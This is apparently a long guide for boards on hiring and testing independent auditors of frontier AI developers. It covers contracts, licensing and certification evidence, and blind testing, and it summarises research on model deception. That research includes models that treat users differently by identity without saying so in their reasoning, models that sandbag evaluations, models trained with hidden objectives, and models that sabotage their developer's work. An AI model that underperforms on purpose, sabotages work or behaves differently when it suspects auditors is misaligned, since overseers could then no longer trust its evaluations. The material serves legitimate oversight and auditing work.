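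| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor might report that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

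The Illinois Act requires the second kind of statement, because its auditor must report whether the developer followed its own framework. At level 1, auditors take the company's word for most things and cannot see gaps between documents and practice. An Illinois audit therefore seems to need level 2, at least for the parts of the company that the Act covers. An honest answer to the accord's question about whether controls work also seems to need level 2.

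Shallow access can also spoil the technical tests. METR warned that the set-up for its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results (cited in Future of Life Institute, 2026). A board that read only the scores would not have known how little the tests could rule out.

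In December 2026, a board can buy a level 1 audit from several kinds of evaluator. A level 2 audit is possible if the developer opens its records. Companies have begun to accept embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to its staff's. In November, OpenAI announced that the AI company Goodfire would be one, as Bak-Coleman reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). OpenAI has promised access, but that is not yet a completed level 2 audit. Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible when they wrote, so a bidder who offers either should have to explain what has changed.

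The authors estimate, with very high uncertainty, that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A board does not have to settle for level 1 because of the accord's 31 December deadline, which applies only to hiring the auditor.

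### The people on the team

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes a qualified evaluator in more detail than either American text. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. These evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets.

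For the individuals who run evaluations, the Code gives examples of suitable backgrounds:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having developed an evaluation method for that risk that is widely used, or published and peer-reviewed;
- three years of applied work in a directly relevant field.

The Code usefully ties evaluators' qualifications to a particular risk. But these are qualifications for evaluating models, so they won't help a board choose the person who checks release records. The Code also lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days.

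Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, sets a stricter standard. In an interview with Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), he argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it cannot audit the work of a role it lacks. For example, training can teach a model to hide signs of bad behaviour without removing the behaviour, and an auditor who has never trained a large model may mistake the improved test results for progress.

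A board can limit Chiodo's rule to the roles where a fault on its list could arise, since applying the rule to every job at a large developer would exclude almost every evaluator. A director with no technical knowledge can compare the company's organisation chart with the candidate's staff list, mark the roles with no counterpart, and ask the candidate who would examine each one.

Few candidates will meet every requirement with their own staff. Brundage and colleagues expect specialist subcontractors to be common for some time. One lead auditor would coordinate them and take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope, conclusions and report.

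Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that one organisation should do all of this. He distinguishes producing facts, as when a tester breaks into a server, from analysing evidence, as when a reviewer decides whether a company's safety argument holds. The two seem to require very different skills, and he sees little benefit in having security testers work at the organisation that writes the overall assessment.

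The two views can fit together if several organisations do the work and one takes responsibility for it. But the specialists may then miss risks that none of them was assigned to check. A security tester might check whether outsiders can steal the weights, while a model evaluator checks whether the model answers dangerous questions. Neither would learn whether the company's own AI agents could copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the results of security tests, even when the company orders them separately, so that someone is looking for such gaps.

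Before signing, the board should require the lead auditor to name who will review each subcontractor's findings and to accept in writing that it is also responsible for anything a subcontractor omits.

### Models that respond to who is asking

Even a well-staffed team can get a misleading result, because models can behave differently with different users. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports experiments in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, and its collaborators gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. There were 70 identities in each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities, and ordinary Americans. The identity appeared in an email address and a memory file, much as it can in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

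The average effects were small. With the well-known AI people, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by 1.4 percentage points, and its grades for other answers fell by 0.11 points out of 10. The effects were much larger for some individuals. On borderline harmful requests, Claude gave substantive help 8.1 percentage points more often to Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than to ordinary users. It gave such help 13 points less often to Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI.

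An auditor who got the same treatment as Bender would see the model refuse or hold back more than it does with the public, and would overrate its safeguards.

Models other than Claude show the effect too. Zhong and colleagues presented the user as Askell to 24 models from six families, and 22 of them stated lower confidence than they did with ordinary users. The drop was statistically significant in 16. An auditor can't reliably detect this by reading a model's written reasoning. The older GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces, but the latest GPT and Claude models mentioned it in under 3%, even when their behaviour shifted.

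These experiments covered a narrow set of tasks and found no obviously harmful behaviour, but they are a good reason to ask every candidate auditor how it will keep its identity from affecting the results. One sensible answer is to run the same tests from ordinary accounts and from the auditor's own, then compare the results. The developer would have to allow the auditor to use accounts that the developer's systems do not mark as belonging to testers.

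Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs to sample ordinary use and also look for new problems in advance. Steinhardt also admits that the field does not really know how to solve the problem, so a board should be wary of a bidder who claims to have solved it.

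### The bridge at Florida International University

On 15 March 2018, the main span of an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami, killing six people and injuring ten. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the load on a joint near one end of the span and overestimated the joint's strength.

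An independent review should have caught this. Florida required another firm to check the design of a bridge this complex, and FIGG hired the engineering company Louis Berger. According to the NTSB's records, Louis Berger first proposed a ten-week review for $110,000 but agreed to do one in seven weeks for $61,000. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money for it.

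Louis Berger therefore checked the bridge as a finished structure. It certified the plans without checking the joints or the stages of construction, and the bridge failed at a joint during construction.

Florida's transport department lists the firms qualified for each type of work. Its website wrongly listed Louis Berger as qualified to review complex concrete bridges, which would have reassured anyone who checked. Even a correct entry would not have shown that the review left out the bridge's joints. A reader could have found that omission only by comparing the scope of the review with the ways a bridge can collapse.

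The NTSB named the inadequate review as a contributing cause. It also criticised FIGG for failing to recognise how serious the cracks at the joint were and for not getting an independent review of its plan to deal with them. Workers were carrying out that plan when the bridge fell.

An AI audit could go wrong in much the same way. An auditor that tests only the finished product with its safeguards on misses the versions that staff use internally for months before release. If the company changes the model after an incident, an audit of the earlier version does not cover the repair.

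### Terms to fix before hiring

Louis Berger's engineer apparently knew what the review should include but had no contract that paid for that work. A board has the most power to prevent this problem before the auditor signs the contract.

A board or regulator can start from AEF-1, a minimum standard for outside AI evaluations with a checklist for evaluators to complete. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the developer may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and payment may not depend on the result. Evaluators choose their own methods and disclose who they are, what they examined, and any limits on their access or on what they may publish.

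AEF-1 sets minimum standards, and some of them are weak. Bak-Coleman points out that its question about employment covers evaluators who currently work for the developer but not those with a job offer from it. A completed checklist is useful mainly because it shows a director what the auditor was not allowed to do.

The scope should consist of the board's list of faults, the assurance level for each one, and the model versions to test, including internal ones. If the parties leave something out, they should record the exclusion and the reason for it in the contract. The auditor should repeat those exclusions near the front of the final report, where readers will see them even if the report is clean.

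The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data and premises as senior employees doing comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk privately with staff. These conversations may be more useful than documents. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all.

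The contract should also state how long access lasts and how it can be renewed, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends for joint testing programmes. Otherwise the developer can let access lapse after an unwelcome finding. Security rules such as requiring company laptops and limiting copying are reasonable, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes a warning that too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine its independence. The parties should agree who keeps the notes before they contain any unwelcome findings.

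No list of faults will be complete, so the auditor needs freedom to widen the inquiry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as problems emerge. This takes money, so a board could set aside perhaps a fifth of the audit budget for the auditor to spend on unexpected leads without asking management. If the company refuses access the auditor needs to follow such a lead, the board's committee should settle the dispute within days. An unjustified refusal should count against the company in the report.

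The auditor should have the right to publish its findings by a fixed date and to speak to the board at any time without going through management. The company can see a draft and correct factual errors, but the auditor should keep a record of every change the company requests.

Redaction is harder to settle. Dario Amodei has said that evaluators embedded at Anthropic could publish their findings, but that the company would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. It could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves such a right at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

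Banning all redactions would be dangerous too. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose advice the UK AI Security Institute summarises, defends withholding details such as test questions about biological weapons and methods for defeating safeguards. The AI Evaluator Forum's compromise is a redaction process with a time limit, which allows redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.

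A company could still withhold a great deal as "intellectual property". The contract should therefore let the company remove details, but never hide that a finding exists or how serious it is, and should send any dispute to an arbitrator. The board should receive the full report. Brundage and colleagues also propose that the auditor attest that any public summary is fair. If the auditor refuses, the contract should allow it to say so publicly.

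## What licences and certificates show

Once a board has sent out its list of faults, bidders usually reply with credentials. One employs licensed accountants, another has a certificate with an ISO number, and a third has accreditation. Directors can check in minutes whether these are genuine, but they need longer to work out whether the holder had to show any skill at finding the faults on the list.

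A licence is legal permission to practise, without which nobody may do the work. Certification is a body's statement that a person, organisation or product meets a standard. Accreditation is a formal finding that an auditing or certifying body is competent and impartial. Job titles do not always follow these definitions. In the US, a certified public accountant (CPA) holds a licence, because the law lets only CPAs audit the accounts of public companies. Neither the White House accord nor the Illinois Act requires an AI auditor to have a licence.

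### Two ways an entry requirement can help

An entry requirement can keep out incompetent people. Suppose 100 people apply to become AI auditors and 40 of them are competent. An exam passes 36 of the competent applicants and 24 of the incompetent ones. A board that picked at random from all the applicants would have a 40% chance of getting a competent auditor, while a board that picked at random from those who passed would have a 60% chance. The exam also fails four competent people and may discourage others from applying.

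An entry requirement can also give auditors something to lose. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and would earn another $1 million in profit from the client by keeping quiet. If its licence is worth $20 million, it gains on average by keeping quiet unless the chance of losing the licence is above 5%. The licensing body therefore has to check finished audits and revoke the licences of auditors that hide faults. A body that never does this may still raise competence through its exam, but its licence will do little to keep auditors independent of their clients.

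### The extra year for accountants

Supporters of licensing say it protects buyers who can't judge quality for themselves. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that professions use it to keep out competitors and raise their own incomes, with little or no gain in quality. Both sides expect stricter requirements to mean fewer entrants, so the useful question is whether the people who still enter are any better.

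Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, tested this on American accountants. CPAs had long needed 120 semester hours of college credit (usually four years' work) and a pass in a national exam. Their professional body then pushed for 150 hours, in effect a fifth year, saying this would improve audits. Florida was the first state to require 150 hours, in 1983, and every other US licensing jurisdiction had followed by 2016.

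States adopted the rule in different years, so Barrios could compare universities in states that had adopted it with those in states that had not. The rule cut the number of first-time exam takers by about 15%. In the year before it took effect, that number rose by 21%, presumably because candidates hurried to qualify under the old requirement.

Strong candidates stayed away as well as weak ones. The number who passed all four parts of the exam at one sitting fell by about 10%, and the number who failed all four fell by about 14%. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is not clear that the smaller group of entrants was any stronger. Losing the weakest candidates did not help clients, because those candidates would have failed and never become CPAs. Barrios suggests that strong candidates stayed away because a year of their time was worth more elsewhere.

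This loss did not show in the pass rate. In the raw figures, the share of candidates who passed everything at once rose from 16% to 17% under the rule, while the average number who did so at each university fell from 3.75 to 2.87 per sitting. A board told that a certificate's pass rate has improved should ask how many people passed.

Barrios then looked at careers, using the online résumés of about 17,600 CPAs in 11 states. Among people of the same sex who had started work in the same year, accountants who had qualified under the rule were promoted no faster than the others. Without that adjustment they appeared to be promoted faster, because they had graduated 14 years later on average and promotion had become faster for everyone. The extra study made no significant difference to how soon accountants became partners, how long they stayed at a firm or when they left public accounting, and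 it did not noticeably improve the writing in their job descriptions.

These results assume that career success reflects ability. Barrios found that people with master's degrees were promoted faster, so this measure can detect some differences. Comparing states, Barrios also found that faster promotion and longer stays at a firm went with better audit results. But the study did not count the errors that individual accountants missed, and a firm might promote someone for keeping clients happy, so career success is better evidence of competence than of independence.

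The study also does not show whether the exam is useful, since accountants had to pass it with or without the fifth year. The extra year produced no visible gains, and one likely reason is that candidates could usually take the extra hours in almost any subject. Most states did not require more accounting or business courses than before, and the professional body preferred general education.

The rule also did harm that its supporters had not intended. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter, 2024) found that the number of new candidates fell 13% more among minorities than among others.

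States have since changed their licensing rules. Ohio passed the first of the recent laws in January 2025, and about 42 states and Puerto Rico had new rules by June 2026 (CFO Dive, *Tracking CPA licensure paths*, 2025). Most now let candidates replace the fifth year of college with a second year of work experience, while keeping the 150-hour route as an option. Missouri's version took effect on 28 August (Hagy, *Missouri signs CPA pathway bills into law*, 2026). The mayor of Washington, D.C., signed a similar bill that month, subject to a 30-day review by Congress (Hagy, *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*, 2026).

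The new laws show that when a requirement proves too expensive, a licensing body can keep the exam and offer another way to gain experience. They are not evidence that the fifth year was useless, since the states acted mainly because they were short of accountants.

### Dentists, midwives and engineers

Research on dentists has had similar results. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle, 2000) compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser licensing of dentists. Stricter licensing raised prices but did not make teeth healthier.

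Midwife licensing is the best counterexample. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues, in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), studied American states and cities that began to require licences for midwives between 1900 and 1940. Fewer mothers died in childbirth where midwives needed a licence.

The difference may lie in where each profession started. Dentists and accountants already had to qualify, and the stricter rules only made qualifying harder. Many midwives had practised with no formal training, and examiners could check whether they knew simple precautions such as washing their hands. Like early midwifery, AI auditing has no entry requirement, but it has few simple precautions to teach and test.

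Engineering would be a closer comparison, because engineers also must prevent rare disasters, but the evidence is thin. Serious structural failures are so uncommon that researchers would struggle to detect the effect of a change in licensing. Licensed engineers signed off both the design and the outside review of the footbridge that fell in Miami, so a licence does not guarantee good work. But nobody can tell from one collapse how many bad designs licensing has prevented.

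### The case for a licence

Even so, a good licence would make choosing an auditor faster and less expensive for non-experts. An official at the Illinois emergency management agency could look up an auditor on a public register in a minute. Without a register, each board and agency has to pay for its own investigation, which a small agency may not be able to afford. A licensing body can spread the cost of a demanding exam over every client who later relies on the result.

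A licence can also be withdrawn, which would stop the auditor from working for any client. An unlicensed auditor that hides a fault may lose one client and find another that has not heard about it. A licensed auditor under pressure from a developer's management can reply that it would lose its licence if it gave in. Licensing can therefore support independence even if Barrios is right that more schooling does not improve competence.

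An exam needs right answers, and accounting has them because accountants share a body of principles. Two examiners will usually agree on whether a candidate has applied those principles correctly. AI auditors have no shared rule for how much danger is acceptable, because the Illinois Act leaves each developer to set that level in its own framework.

### What an AI auditor could be examined on

Some of the work is settled enough to test in an exam now, because people have done it in other industries for years. An examiner could give candidates a set of release records and have them find the missing approvals. Security testers could try to break into a practice network. The examiner could also test whether candidates know how to protect confidential material or report a conflict of interest.

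A fair exam on finding a model's dangerous abilities would be harder to write. Examiners can check whether a candidate removes the safeguards and tries several ways of getting the model's best performance. But they may not know what that best performance is, so a candidate who stops too early could look as good as one who found everything.

Skill at detecting deception is even harder to certify, because a certificate might go out of date within months. Auditors who studied for an exam written for older models might have learned to look for mentions of the user's identity in a model's written reasoning, but Zhong and colleagues rarely found such mentions in the latest GPT and Claude models.

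Brundage and colleagues call the standards for how developers and outside assessors work together "nascent", and warn that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise or fall behind the industry. It would therefore be a mistake to create one general licence for AI safety auditors now and treat its holders as qualified for everything. Separate certificates for security testing and for checking records seem reasonable. For assessing dangerous abilities and deception, a short-lived certificate based on practical trials would be better than a permanent one based on an essay exam.

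Licensing requirements can also affect the supply of auditors. People who can test frontier models well can usually earn a great deal elsewhere, so a year of compulsory study might drive away the strongest candidates first. They would give up much less income to take a practical exam that lasts a few days.

### A genuine certificate and a dangerous product

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the approval of TÜV Rheinland, a German safety certifier. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, an organisation that a European government designates to check whether products such as medical devices meet EU rules. In 2010, doctors noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. About 300,000 women had received them (Jeanneaud, 2013, *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal*).

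PIP had filled implants with industrial-grade silicone gel. Medical Xpress' *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body* (2017) reports that this gel cost a seventh as much as the medical kind.

The certificate was genuine, and TÜV Rheinland was entitled to issue it. But *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reported that the company maintained its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. A patient who heard that a safety body had approved an implant would naturally assume that someone had examined the implants.

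French courts disagreed about whether the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, should have done more. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013 for neglecting its duties, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. In January 2017, a court ordered it to pay a provisional €3,000 to each of 20,000 women.

The EU's Court of Justice then ruled that, under European law, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. In 2018, France's highest civil court overturned the 2015 decision because signs of a problem would have obliged the certifier to take specific measures, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019).

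The litigation continued after that. Several appeal courts reached very different decisions in 2021, and the highest court ruled on the case again in 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

In September 2013, before the courts had finished, the EU told notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, check samples and make sure that their staff were fully qualified, as CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* describes. These changes addressed gaps in the old system, since a dishonest manufacturer can prepare for a visit it knows about. A test of the gel could have exposed the fraud, and purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying the wrong kind.

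An AI developer could exploit the same gaps by showing an auditor a well-written testing procedure and then releasing a model that never went through it, or by testing one version and releasing another. To catch this, the auditor has to examine the released model and compare it with the records. The board needs to know whether the certificate required that.

### What an AI auditor can hold in December 2026

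The most developed credential specific to AI auditing concerns management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for AI management systems, and a company can hire a certification body to check that it meets them.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, is for the certification bodies. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, published it in July 2025 as an addition to its general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The chain has three steps:

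1. A developer sets up a management system for its AI work.
2. A certification body audits that system against ISO/IEC 42001.
3. An accreditation body uses ISO/IEC 42006, together with the general rules, to assess whether the certification body is fit to do such audits.

The newer standard covers auditor competence, conflicts of interest, outsourcing, complaints, how long an audit should take, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. The section on audit time is useful to a board because a certifier can easily win business by offering a shorter, cheaper audit. The standard is 31 pages long and costs 159 Swiss francs, so a board can buy a copy and ask a bidder how it calculated its audit time.

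*BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), published by the British standards body BSI, explains that a new certification market needs its own competence criteria for certifiers' staff. That is a sensible reason for the standard, but the criteria cover competence in auditing management systems. Someone could be very good at this without knowing how to elicit a dangerous ability from a model. A research evaluator that does not certify management systems has no reason to hold this accreditation, so a board should not mark it down for lacking it.

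A bidder that says it "follows" ISO/IEC 42006 may not be accredited. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) notes that the document can also be used for peer assessment, in which other certifiers do the checking. The board should ask for the accreditation certificate and confirm that its scope includes ISO/IEC 42001, since the bidder may be accredited only for other kinds of audit.

Accounting firms may offer a SOC 2 report, the standard examination of a company's controls over security and related matters. Only a CPA firm can issue one, but the licence does not guarantee careful work. The American Institute of CPAs has advised its peer reviewers, accountants who examine other firms' work, on handling weak SOC 2 engagements. Firms whose work falls short may have to accept follow-up measures such as outside reviews, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to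 address SOC 2 risks*.

The UK has started with the people who do the assessments. In September 2025, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, which set out plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assessors, as groundwork for a possible certification or registration scheme. The roadmap is a plan, so a bidder that mentions it has not shown that anyone examined the bidder's staff.

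Brundage and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program, which would be closer to what a board needs. It would have several tiers and separate endorsements for particular specialties, so an auditor might be endorsed for information security but not for dangerous abilities. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

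The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal body that would accredit AI auditors against minimum benchmarks and assign them to audits. Both proposals would give auditors a credential they could lose. Both would also need an exam for skills that experts are still working out, although a specialty endorsement could start with the settled ones.

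| Credential | What it certifies | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPA licence | That a person met the education, experience and exam requirements for auditing company accounts | Knowledge of AI models |
| SOC 2 report | That an accounting firm examined a company's controls over security and related matters | How the company's models behave, and any controls outside the report's scope |
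| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That a company's system for managing AI meets the standard | Whether a particular model is safe |
| Accreditation using ISO/IEC 42006 | That a certification body is fit to audit those management systems | Skill at testing models or attacking their safeguards |
| Programme proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Would certify auditors by tier and specialty | Does not yet exist |

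### Questions to ask about a certificate

A board can send these questions to the bidder and then check the answers with whoever issued the certificate. It should also mark which faults on the list each certificate covers. The bidder needs to show its skill in some other way for every fault left unmarked.

- **Whose name is on it?** A certificate may belong to the firm, one employee or a subcontractor. If it belongs to a person, that person should be on the audit team.
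- **What did the holder have to do?** Finding hidden faults in a realistic system is much better evidence than attending a course or paying a membership fee.
- **Did the examiner look at the thing itself?** The answer for PIP would have been that the certifier inspected the manufacturing process and left the implants alone.
- **How many applicants failed last year?** If nearly everyone passed, either the applicants were excellent or the exam was easy. The board should ask to see an old exam.
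- **Has anyone ever lost it, and why?** A body that has withdrawn certificates for missed or hidden faults gives its members a reason to be careful. One that has withdrawn them only for unpaid fees does not.
- **When did the holder last take a test, and on which models?** For work on deception or dangerous abilities, a test from two years ago says little about skill with current models.
- **Who checks the issuer?** The board should look for the issuer on the accreditation body's own register, and read the scope as well as the name. Even an official list can be wrong, as Florida's was about the firm that reviewed the Miami footbridge.

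## Testing candidates on cases with known answers

After a board marks which faults a bidder's certificates cover, the unmarked ones are likely to include dangerous abilities and deception, where certificates are weakest. The board can test directly whether the bidder can find these faults by using known-answer tests, as in the earlier example, where a director checks a candidate's report against a sealed list of planted faults.

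The score measures only competence, not independence, because a candidate has no client to offend during a test.

### Building and marking the cases

The board needs a specialist to build the cases. The specialist should have no stake in the result, which rules out the candidates, their competitors and the developer's staff. The developer may still have to supply a model or a copy of its records.

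The builder works from the board's list of faults. To test whether a candidate would notice a model released without sign-off, the builder could copy 200 release records and delete one approval from the copies. To test whether the candidate can find weak safeguards, the builder needs a model whose safeguards a second specialist has already broken. The second specialist should confirm every fault before the builder seals the list, so that candidates don't lose marks for missing a fault that isn't there.

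Some cases should have no fault. Otherwise, a candidate could get full marks by raising the alarm every time. Suppose six cases out of ten are faulty and four are clean. One candidate finds five of the six faults and raises no false alarms. Another finds all six but also reports serious faults in three of the clean cases. Those false alarms would waste the engineers' time and give management an excuse to ignore the candidate's reports. The board should therefore record both the faults found and the false alarms, and should not tell candidates how many cases are clean.

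Only the builder and the second specialist should know the answers until all candidates have submitted their reports. An outside lawyer can hold the list. Candidates should take the test in the same week, since later candidates may hear about the cases from earlier ones. They should also get the access and working hours that the real contract would give them.

Directors can mark the answers themselves if the question is "Which of these ten systems has a serious fault?" Written findings are harder to mark. Suppose a known fault is that a contractor's account can download the model's weights, and the candidate wrote that "access controls need improvement". The test's builder should decide before the test what counts as finding the fault, for example by requiring the report to name the account. Two people can then mark each report separately, with the candidate's name removed.

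A candidate may also say that the list is wrong. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a procedure for AI fact-checkers that would work here too. A fact-checker that disagrees with the official answer must submit evidence and written reasons, and an auditor, who can be a human expert, compares that case with the official answer. A board could pay an outside specialist to settle such disputes and correct every candidate's marks if the challenger is right.

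### What laboratories learned from open and blind tests

Laboratories have long taken tests of this kind, called proficiency tests. *Interlaboratory Comparative Tests in Ready-Mixed Concrete Quality Assessment* explains that, under the international standard, an organiser has at least two laboratories examine the same or similar objects and judges their results by criteria set in advance. Most of these tests are open, meaning the laboratory knows which samples are tests. In a blind test, the sample is disguised as ordinary work.

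*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared open and blind testing of laboratories that measure lead in blood. Up to 42 certified laboratories received samples from the same batches both openly, as tests, and disguised as specimens from ordinary patients. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater. The laboratories got 4.5% of the open samples wrong and 17.7% of the blind ones.

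In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on the blind samples. Seven of the 22 passed the open test but would have failed the blind one. Most of the differences were too small to matter to patients, but two of those seven laboratories had gross discrepancies that called for further investigation.

Laboratories can get this advantage without cheating. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how a laboratory may measure a test sample several times and report the average, even though it measures ordinary samples only once. People also tend to work differently when they know someone is evaluating them. According to anecdotal evidence, some laboratories stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test sample arrives.

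An AI auditor could do much the same. It might give the test to its two best people, let them work through the weekend and have a senior colleague check the report, then send someone else after winning the contract. An open test shows the candidate's best work, but the board would be buying the candidate's usual work. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, because a candidate that misses obvious faults while trying to impress will probably miss them later too.

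The board can reduce this advantage by requiring the people named in the contract to take the test and limiting their hours. To remove it, the board would need a test the auditor does not recognise.

### Blind tests at a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, began blind testing its own analysts in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. A quality division, separate from the analysts, makes up cases and submits them through the police property room. For a drink-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol content, removes the seller's label and fills in the forms for an invented driver. By 2018, the target was for blind tests to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework.

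Between September 2015 and December 2018, the division submitted 973 cases. The analysts finished 901, all satisfactorily, and recognised only 51 as tests. In another 40, firearms examiners knew they were blindly checking a colleague's work. Small details gave some of the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat to be a police officer's, one crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it, and one examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection.

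Analysts who spot a test get a Starbucks gift card, and those who wrongly call a real case a test pay $1. Analysts have to explain what made them suspicious, which helps the quality division make better test cases. A board could offer its auditor a similar reward.

The perfect score needs some interpretation because the laboratory marked its own work. In one case, the supervisor and the analyst both missed a ticked box asking for fingerprint processing. The laboratory still counted every case as satisfactory but added another check to prevent the same mistake.

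The marking rules mattered even more in the firearms section, where examiners judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" in about four in ten of the comparisons that had a definite answer, including 31% of those where the same gun had fired both items and 74% of those where different guns had.

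The laboratory accepted these undecided answers because some of the evidence was deliberately poor, and an honest examiner should admit when the evidence is not good enough. If it had counted them as errors, the error rate would have been about 40% instead of zero. But an AI auditor could protect its score by writing "we could not determine this" whenever a case is hard. The builder should decide beforehand which cases a competent auditor should be able to settle, and the board should count undecided answers separately.

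A board can test an auditor by planting faults inside a real audit, for example by adding an invented release with a missing approval to the records that the auditor will sample. It can't disguise the whole audit as somebody else's, because the auditor knows who its client is. The contract should say that faults may be planted, without saying when or where. They should stay in records and test copies, because weakening a live safeguard would create a real danger. Someone outside the audited team must keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all afterwards. The board can also use back-checks, in which a second team re-examines part of what the auditor examined. Researchers arranged back-checks of this kind for environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

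### Auditing games with AI models

AI researchers have run their own known-answer tests, which they call auditing games. One group trains a model to have a fault, and another tries to find it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the animals biologists study.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model that secretly pursued high scores from the system that graded it in training. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, we can't tell how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill. Still, the result is a good reason not to give candidates more access in a test than they will have in the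 audit.

The four teams had only one model to examine and no clean one to compare it with. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that included clean models. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Two of the three clean models had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging, and a referee enforced the rules.

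After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each clean model was sandbagging. It also wrote that it was confident only one model should be deployed, and that model was one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team raised its score to two out of five, still worse than tossing a coin. Counting only the sandbaggers would have made the team's result look much better, at one out of two correct.

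The results were far better in an auditing game at Anthropic. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two that were not trained to do so. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, helped by an automated auditing agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The chance of doing that by random guessing is 1 in 32.

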